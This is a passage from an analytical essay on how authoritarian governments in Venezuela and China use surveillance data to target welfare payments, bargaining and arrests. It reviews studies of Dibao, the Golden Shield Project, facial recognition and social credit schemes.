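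The Barinas results fit Stokes's theory better, because the extra food went mostly to people who had reason to vote against the government. The Venezuelan system could record only what Nichter's theory requires, but it reached mild opponents, as Stokes's theory predicts. For this targeting to work, recipients had to believe that someone would know how they voted.

### Why belief can be enough

Some officials encouraged that belief. A woman who helped run food deliveries in the city of Barinas told Reuters that government managers had instructed her to say votes could be tracked. "We'll find out if you voted for or against," she told recipients. DFRLab says that in 2018 people came to believe a rumour that the QR code revealed how they had voted.

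Suppose a woman's food boxes are worth 100 dollars a year, and she would give up 30 dollars to vote for the opposition. She votes for the government if she thinks she has more than a 30 per cent chance of losing a year's food by voting against it. She doesn't know the true chance, so a government can influence her vote by spreading a rumour, which costs far less than watching every ballot.

Such a belief is also hard to disprove. Someone who votes against the government and keeps her food learns that the threat was probably empty, but she can share this only by admitting how she voted. The card made the rumour plausible. People knew the government had their medical records and bank transfers, and some had just handed the card to a party worker outside the polling station. Those who remembered Maisanta had seen an earlier government use a list this way.

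The July 2024 presidential election showed the limits of this kind of control. The food boxes still reached most households, but tally sheets that opposition volunteers collected from most of the voting machines showed their candidate, Edmundo González, winning about two thirds of the vote. The authorities still declared Maduro the winner, and DFRLab describes the election as stolen. Either most people no longer believed that anyone could see their votes, or they wanted change enough to risk losing the food boxes.

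The government then turned to force. It updated VenApp, an app for reporting broken water pipes and other public service faults, so that people could also report protesters and opposition organisers. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores soon after. In July 2025 Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful figures in the government, said on television that street cameras had helped identify people who protested after the election.

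### The platform after Maduro

US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug and weapons charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and has worked closely with the United States. But according to the EUAA's *Aftermath of US intervention*, the structure of Maduro's authoritarian government remained in place. DFRLab found in March that the government's surveillance systems were still fully operational.

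The government was still making payments through Patria in November 2026. On 13 November, Aray (2026), in *Pagan Bono de Contingencia de noviembre*, reported a payment to vulnerable families affected by earthquakes. Three days later, the state news agency announced a November payment of 135,000 bolívares to public workers (Pacheco, 2026, *Activan pago del Ingreso Integral y Bono Especial de Fin de Año*). On 30 November, government staff began to receive a second instalment of 46,250 bolívares, according to CiudadCCS's *Sistema Patria inicia entrega de segunda parte del Ingreso Integral*.

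People received these payments because of their jobs or their losses in the earthquakes, and the announcements don't link the payments to politics. But public workers receive part of their income through a platform that can record whom they send money to and whether they voted.

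## China: paying people who protest or petition

Local officials in China have long paid individual citizens to drop a protest, and have sometimes paid people before they began one. The officials decided whom to pay based on neighbours' gossip and their own judgement, so these cases show what individually targeted cooptation achieves without software and what problems it causes.

The state's wider effort to prevent or end strikes, street protests and petitions is called stability maintenance (*weiwen*). Petitioning means taking a complaint to a government office, and people whose complaints aren't resolved locally can take them to the provincial capital or Beijing. County officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and those superiors grade them partly on how little unrest the county has. Serious unrest can cancel out good results on everything else.

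Few of these protests endanger the Communist Party. *Buying Inertia*, Pan's (2015) dissertation on Chinese welfare, cites research on autocrats who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 68 per cent of them and popular uprisings removed 11 per cent. Pan argues that Chinese officials pay to prevent small disruptions even when the regime is in no danger. This gives ordinary people bargaining power, because a farmer who has lost his land can hurt a county official's career by taking a train to Beijing to petition.

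### Haggling over the price of peace

The sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang (2013) observed this trade in Beijing and Shenzhen. They describe officials haggling with protesters much as buyers and sellers do, and steering other complaints into mediation or the courts, where disputes become a matter of procedure. Officials also do favours for residents who help them keep order. The Communist state had made economic concessions to protesters before, but Lee (2014), in *State & Social Protest*, argues that leaders used to set the terms from above, whereas officials now bargain over them with protesters everywhere.

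Protesters learned from this that, in the words of a popular saying, a big disturbance brings a big settlement, a small disturbance a small one, and no disturbance none.

Pan retells a case from Jiangxi province that shows how payments can rise. In 2006 a group of army veterans petitioned together, and the county gave each of them 100 yuan a month, about 12 dollars at the time. The next year they petitioned again, and the county raised the payment to 200 yuan and promised to increase it by 15 per cent every year, enough to double it again in five years. In 2010 thousands of veterans gathered in the main square of the provincial capital, sang revolutionary songs and asked for benefits. Local officials brought them home, bought them dinner and assured them that the benefits would come.

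The veterans took the money and came back for more. They did not have to refuse the first offer to hide how little they would accept, as people do under the ratchet effect. Other people noticed, including a Mr Xiong, who had worked for the government for six months in the 1960s. He saw a veteran from his village get benefits and decided to petition for his own. He wasn't confident of success, but he had time to spare.

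### Pressure through relatives

Besides paying protesters, local officials put pressure on them through people they know. *Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien, 2013) describes how officials look into activists' social ties when a protest begins and find relatives, friends and people from the same town who might help to stop it. They form these people into a work team and send them to persuade the protesters to give up. Team members who fail may lose their salary or their job, or face prosecution.

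Suppose a man would drop a complaint about his demolished house for 5,000 yuan. Officials tell his sister, a teacher, that she will lose 6,000 yuan in salary unless he drops it. If he minds her loss half as much as his own, he will accept 3,000 yuan less, so officials can settle with him for 2,000. If the threat works, the sister keeps her salary.

Hassan and colleagues see a similar logic in the Tunisian state's arrests of activists' brothers, since in both cases the state reaches one person through another. Chinese officials rely more on affection and obligation, and reserve punishment for relatives who won't help. The method works only some of the time, depending on how much power officials have over the team members. A cousin who runs his own shop in another province has less to fear than a teacher on the county payroll. O'Brien and Deng (2017), in *Preventing Protest One Person at a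 Time*, apply the same idea to pressure on individuals and call it psychological coercion.

### Welfare for people who might make trouble

Bargaining starts after somebody has caused trouble, but Pan's research concerns earlier payments, made through China's minimum income programme, Dibao. Dibao gives cash to households whose income falls below a line set by the local government. It began in Shanghai in 1993, and cities adopted it widely to calm workers who had lost their jobs in state-owned firms. In 2017 it supported 12.6 million people in cities and 40.5 million in the countryside. Leng's *How China's 'dibao' social safety net is being used to silence dissent* cites a 2012 Chinese study which found that only 20 to 30 per cent of entitled households received the money, so somebody has to choose which ones do.

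Pan compares two families who lived ten minutes' walk apart in the coastal city of Qingdao. Mrs Wang and her husband sold mops and wash basins on the street. Her husband was injured, and she feared she could not make ends meet once her nine-year-old son went back to school. The residents' committee, which runs government programmes in the neighbourhood, told her not to apply because she could find another job or ask relatives for help.

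Mr Li, a healthy man in his 40s who was not working, had recently left prison and was threatening to petition and protest about an injury he had suffered there. His committee heard of this from its block captains, mostly older women who live in the neighbourhood and report on who is ill, pregnant or unhappy. The committee's director and a police officer visited him repeatedly. The committee then got him several hundred yuan a month from Dibao to "stabilize his mental state", in its words.

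The two neighbourhoods had similar residents, and the money came from higher levels of government in both. Pan thinks the difference was that Mr Li's committee knew what its residents were planning. Mrs Wang's block captains barely knew their neighbours, so her committee was cautious and paid only the old and the severely disabled.

To test this, Pan sent student interviewers to 100 neighbourhoods in four cities in 2013, and 97 took part. The interviewers asked each committee what kinds of people received Dibao. They also asked residents whether the neighbourhood had block captains and for their own captain's name. Pan counted a neighbourhood as well informed if all the residents interviewed knew that it had captains and at least a third could give their captain's surname. Nearly every neighbourhood had captains, but only 28 of 88 met this standard.

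Pan used former prisoners as a stand-in for people whom officials see as a risk. After adjusting for signs of local income and migration, Pan estimated these chances:

| Dibao recipients include at least one | Well-informed neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Former prisoner | 43 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Disabled person | 80 per cent | 97 per cent |

The result rests on few cases. Only 12 of the 78 neighbourhoods with data had any former prisoners on Dibao, and the true gap in the first row could be as small as one percentage point. Pan had no count of the former prisoners living in each place. Helping people who leave prison is ordinary crime prevention, and when committees named an offence, it was mostly drug use. Pan replies that the state increasingly uses drug detention centres for people it cannot prosecute, and that many Chinese prisoners were jailed for protest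 or banned worship. In 2012 the courts handled cases against more than 350,000 people for disturbing social order.

Cities also tended to hand out extra Dibao benefits before periods when they expected protests, such as the annual meetings of local legislatures, and in places where they feared unrest more. These extra benefits went to Dibao households in general, so officials were targeting by date and district rather than by individual.

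### The visits that come with the money

Pan developed this work into a book, *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), which presents Dibao as a form of control as well as a bribe. According to a review by Vortherms (2022), the Party became alarmed about hidden opposition after demonstrations in 1999 by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government then banned. Concern with security then "seeped" into unrelated policies, including welfare. Officials began to enrol in Dibao people from what the police call the targeted population, a list of potential troublemakers that includes people suspected of illegal religious activity.

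Pan calls the result repressive assistance. The money gives officials a reason to visit recipients at home, and recipients must report on their daily lives to keep it. These visits look less like surveillance than police visits would. Recipients also come to depend on the money and to feel obliged to the people who bring it.

Introvigne, a sociologist writing in a magazine that campaigns for religious liberty, recounts one of Pan's cases. An engineer in Xi'an, Mr Zhao, joined a banned religious group with his family after praying with its members for his mother-in-law, who recovered from cancer. The authorities sent him to prison and then to a re-education camp. They put his relatives on Dibao and kept them under surveillance at home. The block captain told Pan that she wanted to rescue the family from dangerous beliefs, and that she raised their benefits if they promised to stop praying.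 Dibao is officially unconditional, but for this family it came with conditions, and the block captain judged whether they had met them.

It is unclear how well this works. The book's chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* uses a national survey and reports that repressive assistance may not reduce protest and petitioning among targeted people on average, though it does deter some specific activities. Two Falun Gong members on Dibao told Pan that they were very afraid and wanted to avoid the government's attention. They had also been detained, so the money may have had little to do with their caution.

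### An experiment with a hint of protest

These cases can't show whether a threat changes how officials behave, because people who make threats may differ from people who don't. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, avoided this problem by writing to county governments as an invented applicant. They used the online forums where citizens can ask for help, and were able to post in 2,103 of China's 2,869 counties.

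Every county received the same basic letter. The writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son had school fees to pay, and the residents' committee had refused them Dibao, and he asked whether the county could help. A quarter of the counties, picked at random, got only this letter. The others got an additional sentence or two that hinted at collective action, threatened to report the matter to higher officials, or claimed loyalty. The hint at collective action was mild. The writer said that people around him had the same problem and that "we'll try to figure out what we can do together".

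| Addition to the letter | Counties that replied | Counties that replied where anyone could read it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Hint at collective action | 42 per cent | About 31 per cent |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 40 per cent | About 26 per cent |
| Claim to be a loyal, long-standing Party member | 36 per cent | About 25 per cent |

The hint at collective action and the threat to complain upward clearly raised the number of replies. The increase for the loyal Party member was small enough to be chance. The hint at collective action also raised the share of counties that gave specific information about Dibao, from 13 to 19 per cent. In a county that grades its officials on stability, the two threats work in much the same way, because a protest is one of the surest ways for superiors to hear of a problem.

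The letter writer was fictional, so the experiment measured replies, not payments. A county could reply politely to a threatening letter and still refuse the writer's request. But the result fits the pattern in the neighbourhoods, and random assignment rules out the explanation that people who threaten are treated differently because they are poorer or more persistent.

The public replies are harder to reconcile with Pan's account. A ruler who pays people not to protest would prefer that nobody noticed, because those who notice may threaten to protest too, whereas rewards for voting work better when others see them and want them. Yet officials answered letters hinting at collective action more openly than ordinary ones. Perhaps they wanted to reach the writer's neighbours, who supposedly had the same complaint, or thought a few lines of advice conceded nothing.

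### What the neighbours think

Payments are hard to hide because neighbourhoods use notice boards to list Dibao recipients and the sum each household gets, a practice meant to prevent favouritism. Residents can't tell from these lists why a household receives the money.

In Pan's survey, 55 per cent of committees with former prisoners on Dibao were likely to name residents' complaints as a main difficulty of the programme, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Having disabled recipients made no clear difference. Residents in Qingdao complained that the state was rewarding criminals while ordinary citizens got nothing, and some called the recipients hoodlums who did nothing but gamble and play mahjong. A woman who ran Dibao in Wuhan said disappointed applicants pounded on tables and chairs.

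According to the chapter *Triggering Backlash* in Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats*, people whom officials turn away are more likely to protest and bargain for Dibao. Pan used machine learning to identify reports of street protests in social media posts, and found more protests about welfare in cities that gave more Dibao to targeted people. Residents of such places also think less of their local government, according to *Buying time*, a review of the book in China Books Review.

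The direction of cause is uncertain, because cities with many welfare protests may respond by steering more money to likely troublemakers. Pan's dissertation, drawing on conversations with neighbourhood committees, also found no particular difference in protest between neighbourhoods that paid such people and those that didn't, and residents mostly took their anger to the committee itself. The protests in the book stayed small and local, and local administrators are good at defusing them. The policy may therefore lose officials more goodwill and time than control. Even so, buying off a few people has not made these cities measurably calmer.

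### Why it pays to look dangerous

If officials pay people who seem likely to cause trouble, others have a reason to appear that way. Suppose Dibao pays 300 yuan a month, or 3,600 a year, and a threat to petition raises a poor man's chance of getting it from 10 to 30 per cent. The threat raises his expected income by 720 yuan a year. If the time and embarrassment of making it are as bad for him as losing 200 yuan, he gains by making the threat, even if he would never have petitioned.

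Pan gives the example of a community of 100 households, 40 of which are poor enough to qualify. Five of these are destitute, and six others might protest. A committee that knew this could pay only those 11. But if the other 29 poor households work out why the six were chosen, each has a reason to make its own threat. A committee that gave in to all of them would pay all 40, returning to a universal benefit for the poor.

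Officials have some defences against people who try to look dangerous to get paid. They can pay people before any disruption, so that the money does not look like a reward for it. They can use details that the neighbours don't know, and they can hide behind complicated rules. They can also pay people for features that nobody would fake. As Pan points out, hardly anyone would go to prison to claim Dibao afterwards, but a hint in an online letter is easy to write. The incentive to look dangerous therefore depends on how hard the signs of danger are to produce, whether officials or software judge them.

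Another defence is to pay now and punish later. Suppose that people who make threats run a 5 per cent risk of detention, which they would give 15,000 yuan to avoid. The risk costs them the equivalent of 750 yuan, more than the 720 they expect to gain, so bluffing is no longer worthwhile. A man who values pressing his grievance at 1,000 yuan would still come forward. Punishment therefore deters opportunists but not determined petitioners, which is what an official with a limited budget wants. China's prosecutions for disturbing social order show that the state has the means to do this.

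But the same risk also silences people who are truly angry and only slightly less determined. Officials hear fewer bluffs but get less warning, and people who stay silent may still join a protest that somebody else starts, as in Kuran's model. Officials who jail people after settling with them will also find it harder to settle with the next group, which will have good reason to distrust the offer and continue to Beijing. Punishing only a few organisers avoids some of these problems, but it teaches people to protest without visible leaders. Officials in Jiangxi could have used force against the veterans, but they were still buying them dinner four years after the first payment.

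### What software adds

The Chinese system relies on people to tell officials who is angry, and Pan doubts that officials can easily expand it. Residents confide in a block captain because they trust her, and she risks that trust whenever she reports them. Many neighbourhoods also have newer "network captains", usually college-trained young women who live elsewhere, but in 2012 and 2013 few residents knew who they were. The system is also an imprecise political tool. In a China Books Review (2024) interview, the political scientist Minxin Pei said that about 97 per cent of what China's informants report is about ordinary social matters, and only 3 per cent is about people the state regards as enemies.

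Official files also have gaps. The personnel file that follows many Chinese citizens through school and work can be out of date, and some committees kept paying Dibao to a man who had been in prison for a year.

The New York Times reported in 2022 that police in Tianjin had bought software from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, that rates petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. Like Venezuela's Maisanta, such a system works from what people have already done. It suits the preventive repression that Xu (2020) expects from digital surveillance, since officials can use the scores to decide whom to stop at the railway station. A block captain who has visited a petitioner at home and heard about his injury may know what he would accept to stay there, but the scores do not show this.

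## China: what better surveillance did to spending on welfare and police

Software that flags likely petitioners could lead officials either to pay those people or to stop them at the railway station. The most direct evidence of which they choose comes from the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system that reached some counties years before others. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) compares counties that had the system with counties that did not yet have it. Those with it spent more on the police and arrested more activists, while their spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly.

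### Why a ruler who knows more might give less

Xu divides a ruler's opponents into radicals, who dislike the regime enough to organise protests, and moderates, who outnumber them and may join in. A successful protest needs both, so a ruler can prevent it by dealing with either group. The theory has four steps:

1. Radicals cost more to buy than to jail, so the ruler would like to arrest them before they organise anything.
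2. Radicals hide their views, so the ruler often cannot tell who they are.
3. Moderates settle for less, and public goods such as clinics reach them without anyone having to identify them. An uninformed ruler therefore pays for public goods, which leave the radicals without a crowd.
4. Digital surveillance reveals the radicals. The ruler arrests them, which leaves the moderates without organisers, and spends less on public goods.

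Suppose a county has 100 radicals and 3,000 moderates. It can prevent a protest by building a clinic for $1 million, which would keep the moderates at home, or by jailing 80 of the radicals, at $2,000 per prisoner. If only one in 20 of the people the police arrest is a radical, they have to jail 1,600 people, which costs $3.2 million, so the county builds the clinic. If surveillance raises the share to one in two, they have to jail only 160 people, which costs $320,000, so the county doesn't build the clinic.

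Arresting 500 people costs the same as the clinic, so the county switches to arrests once it needs fewer than 500. At 500 arrests, only 80 of the prisoners (16 per cent) are radicals, and the other 420 are false positives. A ruler can therefore prefer arrests even when surveillance is inaccurate, as long as it is good enough to make them cheaper than the clinic. But the arrests would also anger the 420 wrongly jailed people and their families, so a cautious ruler might wait for more accurate surveillance.

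Xu gives three reasons why stable dictatorships seldom rely on individually targeted cooptation, even though it needs the same information as targeted arrests. First, the cost rises with every person paid, and radicals are especially expensive. If each radical in the example wanted 20,000 dollars, buying off 80 of them would cost 1.6 million, ten times as much as jailing them. Second, unequal payments cause resentment, as Pan found among the neighbours of people on Dibao. Third, the commitment problem is worse with radicals, who are more likely than others to take the money and protest anyway.

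These are good reasons not to pay radicals, but weaker reasons not to pay moderates. Information that separates the two groups also shows the ruler who the moderates are. If each of the 3,000 moderates would stay at home for 100 dollars, paying them individually would cost 300,000 dollars, slightly less than the 160 arrests. With 30,000 moderates, it would cost 3 million dollars, and arrests would be much cheaper. The theory's prediction therefore depends on how many moderates there are and how little they would accept, and surveillance could reveal both.

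Xu applies the theory to stable dictatorships that cannot fund themselves from oil or minerals. Xu also suggests that Venezuela's use of the Maisanta list follows the same logic, although Venezuela is an oil state.

### How the system reached the counties

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998, and the central government paid for most of it. The first phase gave local police a database of residents' photographs, addresses and households, and a second database of people to watch closely. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports read identity cards. When a petitioner on the watch list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Other software searched websites for sensitive words, and the police could trace the people who posted them.

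The second phase added street cameras through the 3111 Initiative. About 50 counties had working systems in 2008, another 130 in 2010 and 470 more in 2012. The ministry spread the systems fairly evenly across the provinces, as demonstrations for the rest of the country. Counties with more past political arrests were no more likely to get them. Most of the technology was databases, keyword searches and cameras, although the police later added facial recognition.

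Counties with the system could differ from the others in wealth and other ways, so comparing their spending directly would mislead. Xu instead used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If police spending rose by 50 per cent in counties that got the system and by 40 per cent in the rest, the method would attribute the 10-point gap to the system. This is valid only if spending would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the system, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption can't be tested directly, but police spending in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2006.

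### What happened to spending and arrests

For spending, Xu used the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. By 2005 the first phase was complete in about 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, and incomplete in about 280. The size of the effect depends on the model:

- **The basic comparison** shows that counties with the system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts.
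- **Comparing counties that had spent similar amounts the year before** reduces the estimate to 3.6 per cent. This guards against the possibility that counties already spending heavily on police got the system first.
- **Weighting the other counties** so that their earlier spending closely matches that of counties with the system gives 6.9 per cent.

Xu treats the first two figures as upper and lower limits. The money does not include the cost of the surveillance system itself.

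The figures on arrests come from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which draws on lists compiled by human rights groups. It contains 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017, 82 per cent of which involved political offences such as speech or association. Counties with the new cameras arrested about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. Xu estimates that this almost doubled the number, though from a low base. Across the 650 or so counties with cameras, that is roughly 60 extra arrests a year.

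| Outcome | Phase of the system | Estimated change compared with other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First | 28.8 million yuan more per county |
| Welfare spending | First | 30.7 million yuan less |
| Farm spending | First | 9.9 million yuan less |
| Education spending | First | 4.3 million yuan less, which could be chance |
| Political prisoners | Cameras | About 0.1 more per county each year |
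| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4 per cent fewer |
| Grain harvest | Cameras | 4.7 per cent smaller |
| Welfare centres, welfare beds and school pupils | Cameras | No clear change |

The reductions are relative. Welfare spending still rose in counties with the system, but by less than in the others.

Hospital beds are a better measure of public goods than the grain harvest, because a government provides beds directly, while a harvest also depends on weather, prices and how much farmland has been built on. It is hard to see why street cameras would shrink a harvest unless the counties that got them also cut support for farmers or were already moving away from farming.

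The measure of police spending has problems too. Xu identified the prefectures that had finished the first phase from a ministry list of police bureaus honoured for excellent work. Those bureaus may also be good at securing funding, and the data cover only two years after completion. Police spending also goes towards fighting crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that between 2014 and 2019 crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, and that people there were more satisfied with the government. For residents who mainly worry about burglary, cameras may themselves be a public good rather than a replacement for other public goods.

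The estimate for arrests also assumes that cameras have about the same effect in every county and every year. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warn that this assumption rarely holds, even approximately. *Open Science*, a collection of replications, reports that newer methods that drop the assumption gave broadly similar but highly variable results for 49 panel studies from three leading political science journals. Many of the studies had too little data to be conclusive. This is a reason to trust the direction of Xu's findings more than their exact size.

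### Did welfare shrink or become better aimed?

Xu found that counties with the system spent 28.8 million yuan more on security and 45 million less on welfare, farming and education combined. The cuts were about 60 per cent larger than the increase for security, so shifting money to the police can't fully explain them. This suggests that counties spent less on benefits partly because they needed them less. A county leader could use the difference for big development projects, which help win promotion.

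The 60 per cent figure is uncertain. It includes the fall in education spending, which could be due to chance, and without it the reductions exceed the increase by only 41 per cent. The margins of error are also wide. The fall in welfare spending could plausibly be anywhere from 8 million to 54 million yuan, so the reductions may have been no larger than the increase. Even if they were larger, the county might have wanted the money for roads even without better surveillance.

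Xu acknowledges another explanation and cannot rule it out. Surveillance might reduce welfare spending by helping a county direct benefits to particular people. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 citizens, knowing everyone's acceptance price halved the ruler's bill. In a county budget, that saving would look like less cooptation, even though the ruler would still be buying the support of everyone who had been paid before. The welfare figures include Dibao, which some neighbourhood committees were already giving to likely troublemakers.

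Xu replies that the rise in arrests points to repression. But a county can both arrest organisers and pay their followers, as officials in Pan's research did. The evidence on arrests also comes from cameras after 2006, while the evidence on welfare spending comes from databases before 2008, so together they do not show the same counties replacing welfare spending with arrests. To find out whether counties did both, researchers would need to know who received the money, which county budgets do not record.

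Officials had other reasons to cut welfare. *Central–Local Relations, Accountability, and Defensive Administration* finds that Dibao coverage fell in cities after higher levels of government sent discipline inspectors, especially where the campaign against corruption was intense. Local officials seem to have feared blame for paying the wrong people. If inspections and surveillance reached the same places at about the same time, a study of one could partly measure the effect of the other.

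### Does the effect last?

By 2017, counties with and without the new cameras were arresting similar numbers of activists. Xu suggests that the police may have already jailed most of the dissidents they wanted, or that people had learned to hide. The data cannot separate these explanations, but the difference matters to a ruler. A county with few radicals left can relax, while one that is losing track of them may have to return to paying for public goods.

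A later study, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan 2025), gives some support to the second possibility. It compared national survey answers around the launch of two Chinese surveillance projects. Citizens complied more when surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered how risky it was to disobey.

Surveillance also deters people the police never arrest. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu had more than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about surveillance by software, by human informers, or neither. Reading about either kind made students less willing to protest, largely because they expected fewer others to join. Reading about informers also reduced their trust in other people and their belief that the government was legitimate. Reading about software reduced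 trust only slightly and had no clear effect on belief in the government's legitimacy. A ruler who replaced informers with digital surveillance might therefore deter protest while causing less resentment.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The Golden Shield study measures what counties did with better surveillance, but not whether it prevented unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition did. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from an international database of news stories. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. One contract required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

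Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. A prefecture with about 18 more incidents than usual in one quarter signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Incidents averaged only 2.4 per quarter, but a few prefectures had very many. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose as well. The police then hired fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks.

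Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases. When people are protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or poor visibility affect whether a protest also takes place in a given prefecture, but they have no obvious way to affect police contracts three months later except through unrest. Differences in unrest due to weather were followed by even larger increases in purchases.

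Measuring whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly weather that favors protests affected unrest in different places. The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose police had already bought substantially more facial recognition (one standard deviation more). It was less than half as large where they had also bought many cameras, though cameras alone made no difference.

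Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals did not clearly reduce the effect of the weather, so the result probably does not come from these places being richer or better governed. But the reduction of a quarter is only just distinguishable from chance in the simplest version of the test. The police also chose where to buy, and prefectures that bought a lot may have become stricter in other ways. Because the data come from news stories, unrest could also appear to fall if police broke up protests before reporters heard of them. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) notes that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise.

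Facial recognition mainly helps police identify people who have already turned up to protest, follow them afterwards and frighten others into staying away. It does not estimate what someone would accept in return for staying at home. Beraja and colleagues did not examine welfare, so their results show that the technology makes force more effective, but not that force works better than payment would have.

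The purchases may also affect other countries. Firms that won a police contract after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys tools for repression can therefore improve them and make them easier for other governments to get.

### When payment and force rise together

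Several studies find that repression and cooptation both rise when rulers face more unrest, rather than one replacing the other. *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises Campante, Chor and Li's study of the fall in Chinese exports between 2013 and 2016. A drop in exports of about 841 dollars per worker led to 16 per cent more strikes than the median. Local governments responded by raising security spending by 2 per cent and social spending by 1.7 per cent.

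*Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (Elfstrom 2019) found a similar pattern in 1,471 strikes, protests and riots by Chinese workers between 2003 and 2012. Provinces with more unrest spent more on the paramilitary police, and their courts and mediators also decided more cases at least partly in the workers' favour. Officials typically give the protesters what they want and detain the leaders once things are quiet. Elfstrom argues that officials do both because China allows no independent unions. Without unions to say which demands matter most, officials don't know what would end a dispute. But workers' victories seemed to encourage more unrest, and the balance has since moved towards force under Xi Jinping.

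These findings are compatible with the Golden Shield results because they concern changes in unrest, while the Golden Shield results concern changes in what a ruler knows about individuals. A ruler who faces more unrest has reason to spend more on everything that reduces it. One who faces the same unrest but knows more about individuals can change the mix of measures. If Elfstrom is right about why officials try everything, better information should make them more selective. It could still lead them to choose concessions over arrests if it showed which demands they could meet cheaply to settle a dispute.

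Different kinds of repression also rise together. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, studied dictatorships between 2000 and 2017. When a government increased its digital repression, protest became 4 to 6 percentage points less likely the next year, from a baseline of 58 per cent, but torture and political killings increased. They conclude that digital tools help governments find the people they want to hurt. Only one of the six items in their measure concerns monitoring people on social media. The others cover censorship, shutdowns and state-controlled alternatives, so the study provides little evidence about prediction.

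### Beyond China

The main evidence that AI could change who gets benefits, and not only how many people go to jail, comes from *Targeting Loyalty*, a conference paper by Martínez Pérez on 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. Martínez Pérez starts from the same information problem as Xu but predicts that rulers who know more about individuals will replace universal benefits with benefits for selected people. The paper finds that the spread of AI surveillance is associated with less universal welfare, more clientelism (giving benefits in return for political support), and access to public services that depends more on people's politics.

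If this is right, rulers replace some welfare with arrests, but they also keep paying people they choose. A Chinese county's budget would not show this targeting, because it records how much the county spends on welfare but not who gets it.

The method compares each regime with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between countries, such as a large oil industry or a long tradition of party patronage. It also controls for changes that affected every regime in the same year. With 65 regimes, a pattern is less likely to be peculiar to China. But the method cannot control for something else that changed within a country just as its government bought the technology. For example, a ruler consolidating power might order cameras from abroad and put his party in charge of the food programme in the same year, without either decision causing the other.

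The record of AI surveillance also misses purchases that nobody reported, because it comes from government and campaign group reports, company records and news coverage. The welfare measures come from the Varieties of Democracy project, which relies heavily on country experts to score each government. An expert who has read about a country's new cameras may also score its welfare system more harshly, which would create an apparent link between surveillance and worse welfare.

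Experts' scores can also lead researchers to mistake effect for cause. Frantz and colleagues give the example of Tunisia, where scores for digital repression fell sharply in 2011 because protesters had overthrown the government that year. Someone who compared scores and protests within 2011 might conclude that low repression caused the uprising. Frantz and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the previous year's score, but an expert's general opinion of a government could still affect all its scores.

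National scores also don't show how a government chose the people it paid. Clientelism can increase because party bosses favour their own villages, which they could always do without software. To distinguish this favouritism from individually targeted cooptation, researchers would need records of individual payments and of what the government knew about each recipient, much as economists needed the Maisanta list to measure the harm to Venezuelans who signed a petition.

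## China's social credit: rewards for individuals

Some Chinese cities give each resident a score and publish which conduct raises or lowers it and what benefits a good score brings. This makes it unusually easy to see how a government rewards ordinary people individually. These schemes are a small part of the social credit system, a collection of measures the Chinese government uses to try to make people, companies and public bodies obey the law and keep their promises.

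China has no national social credit score for individuals. Such a score was never planned, according to MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, from a German institute that studies China. Neither the document that launched the system nor any other high-level legal text mentions a personal score, according to a commentary published by GLOBALCIT, a research network on citizenship. Many foreigners nevertheless picture a much grander system. Some news reports described an algorithm that updated a three-digit score for each of 1.4 billion people in real time. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* quotes Mike Pence, then US vice-president, who called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

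### Four systems under one name

SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* separates four kinds of scheme, which different bodies run for different purposes.

| Scheme | Who runs it | What it draws on | What it can mean for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and regulators | Serious breaches of the law, mostly unpaid court judgments | No flights, high-speed trains or luxury hotels |
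| Financial credit reports | The state | Borrowing and repayment | Easier or harder loans |
| City point schemes | Some city governments | Official records and volunteering | Small discounts and, in a few places, penalties |
| Commercial scores, such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit | Technology companies | Customer data | Rentals without a deposit and faster hotel check-in |

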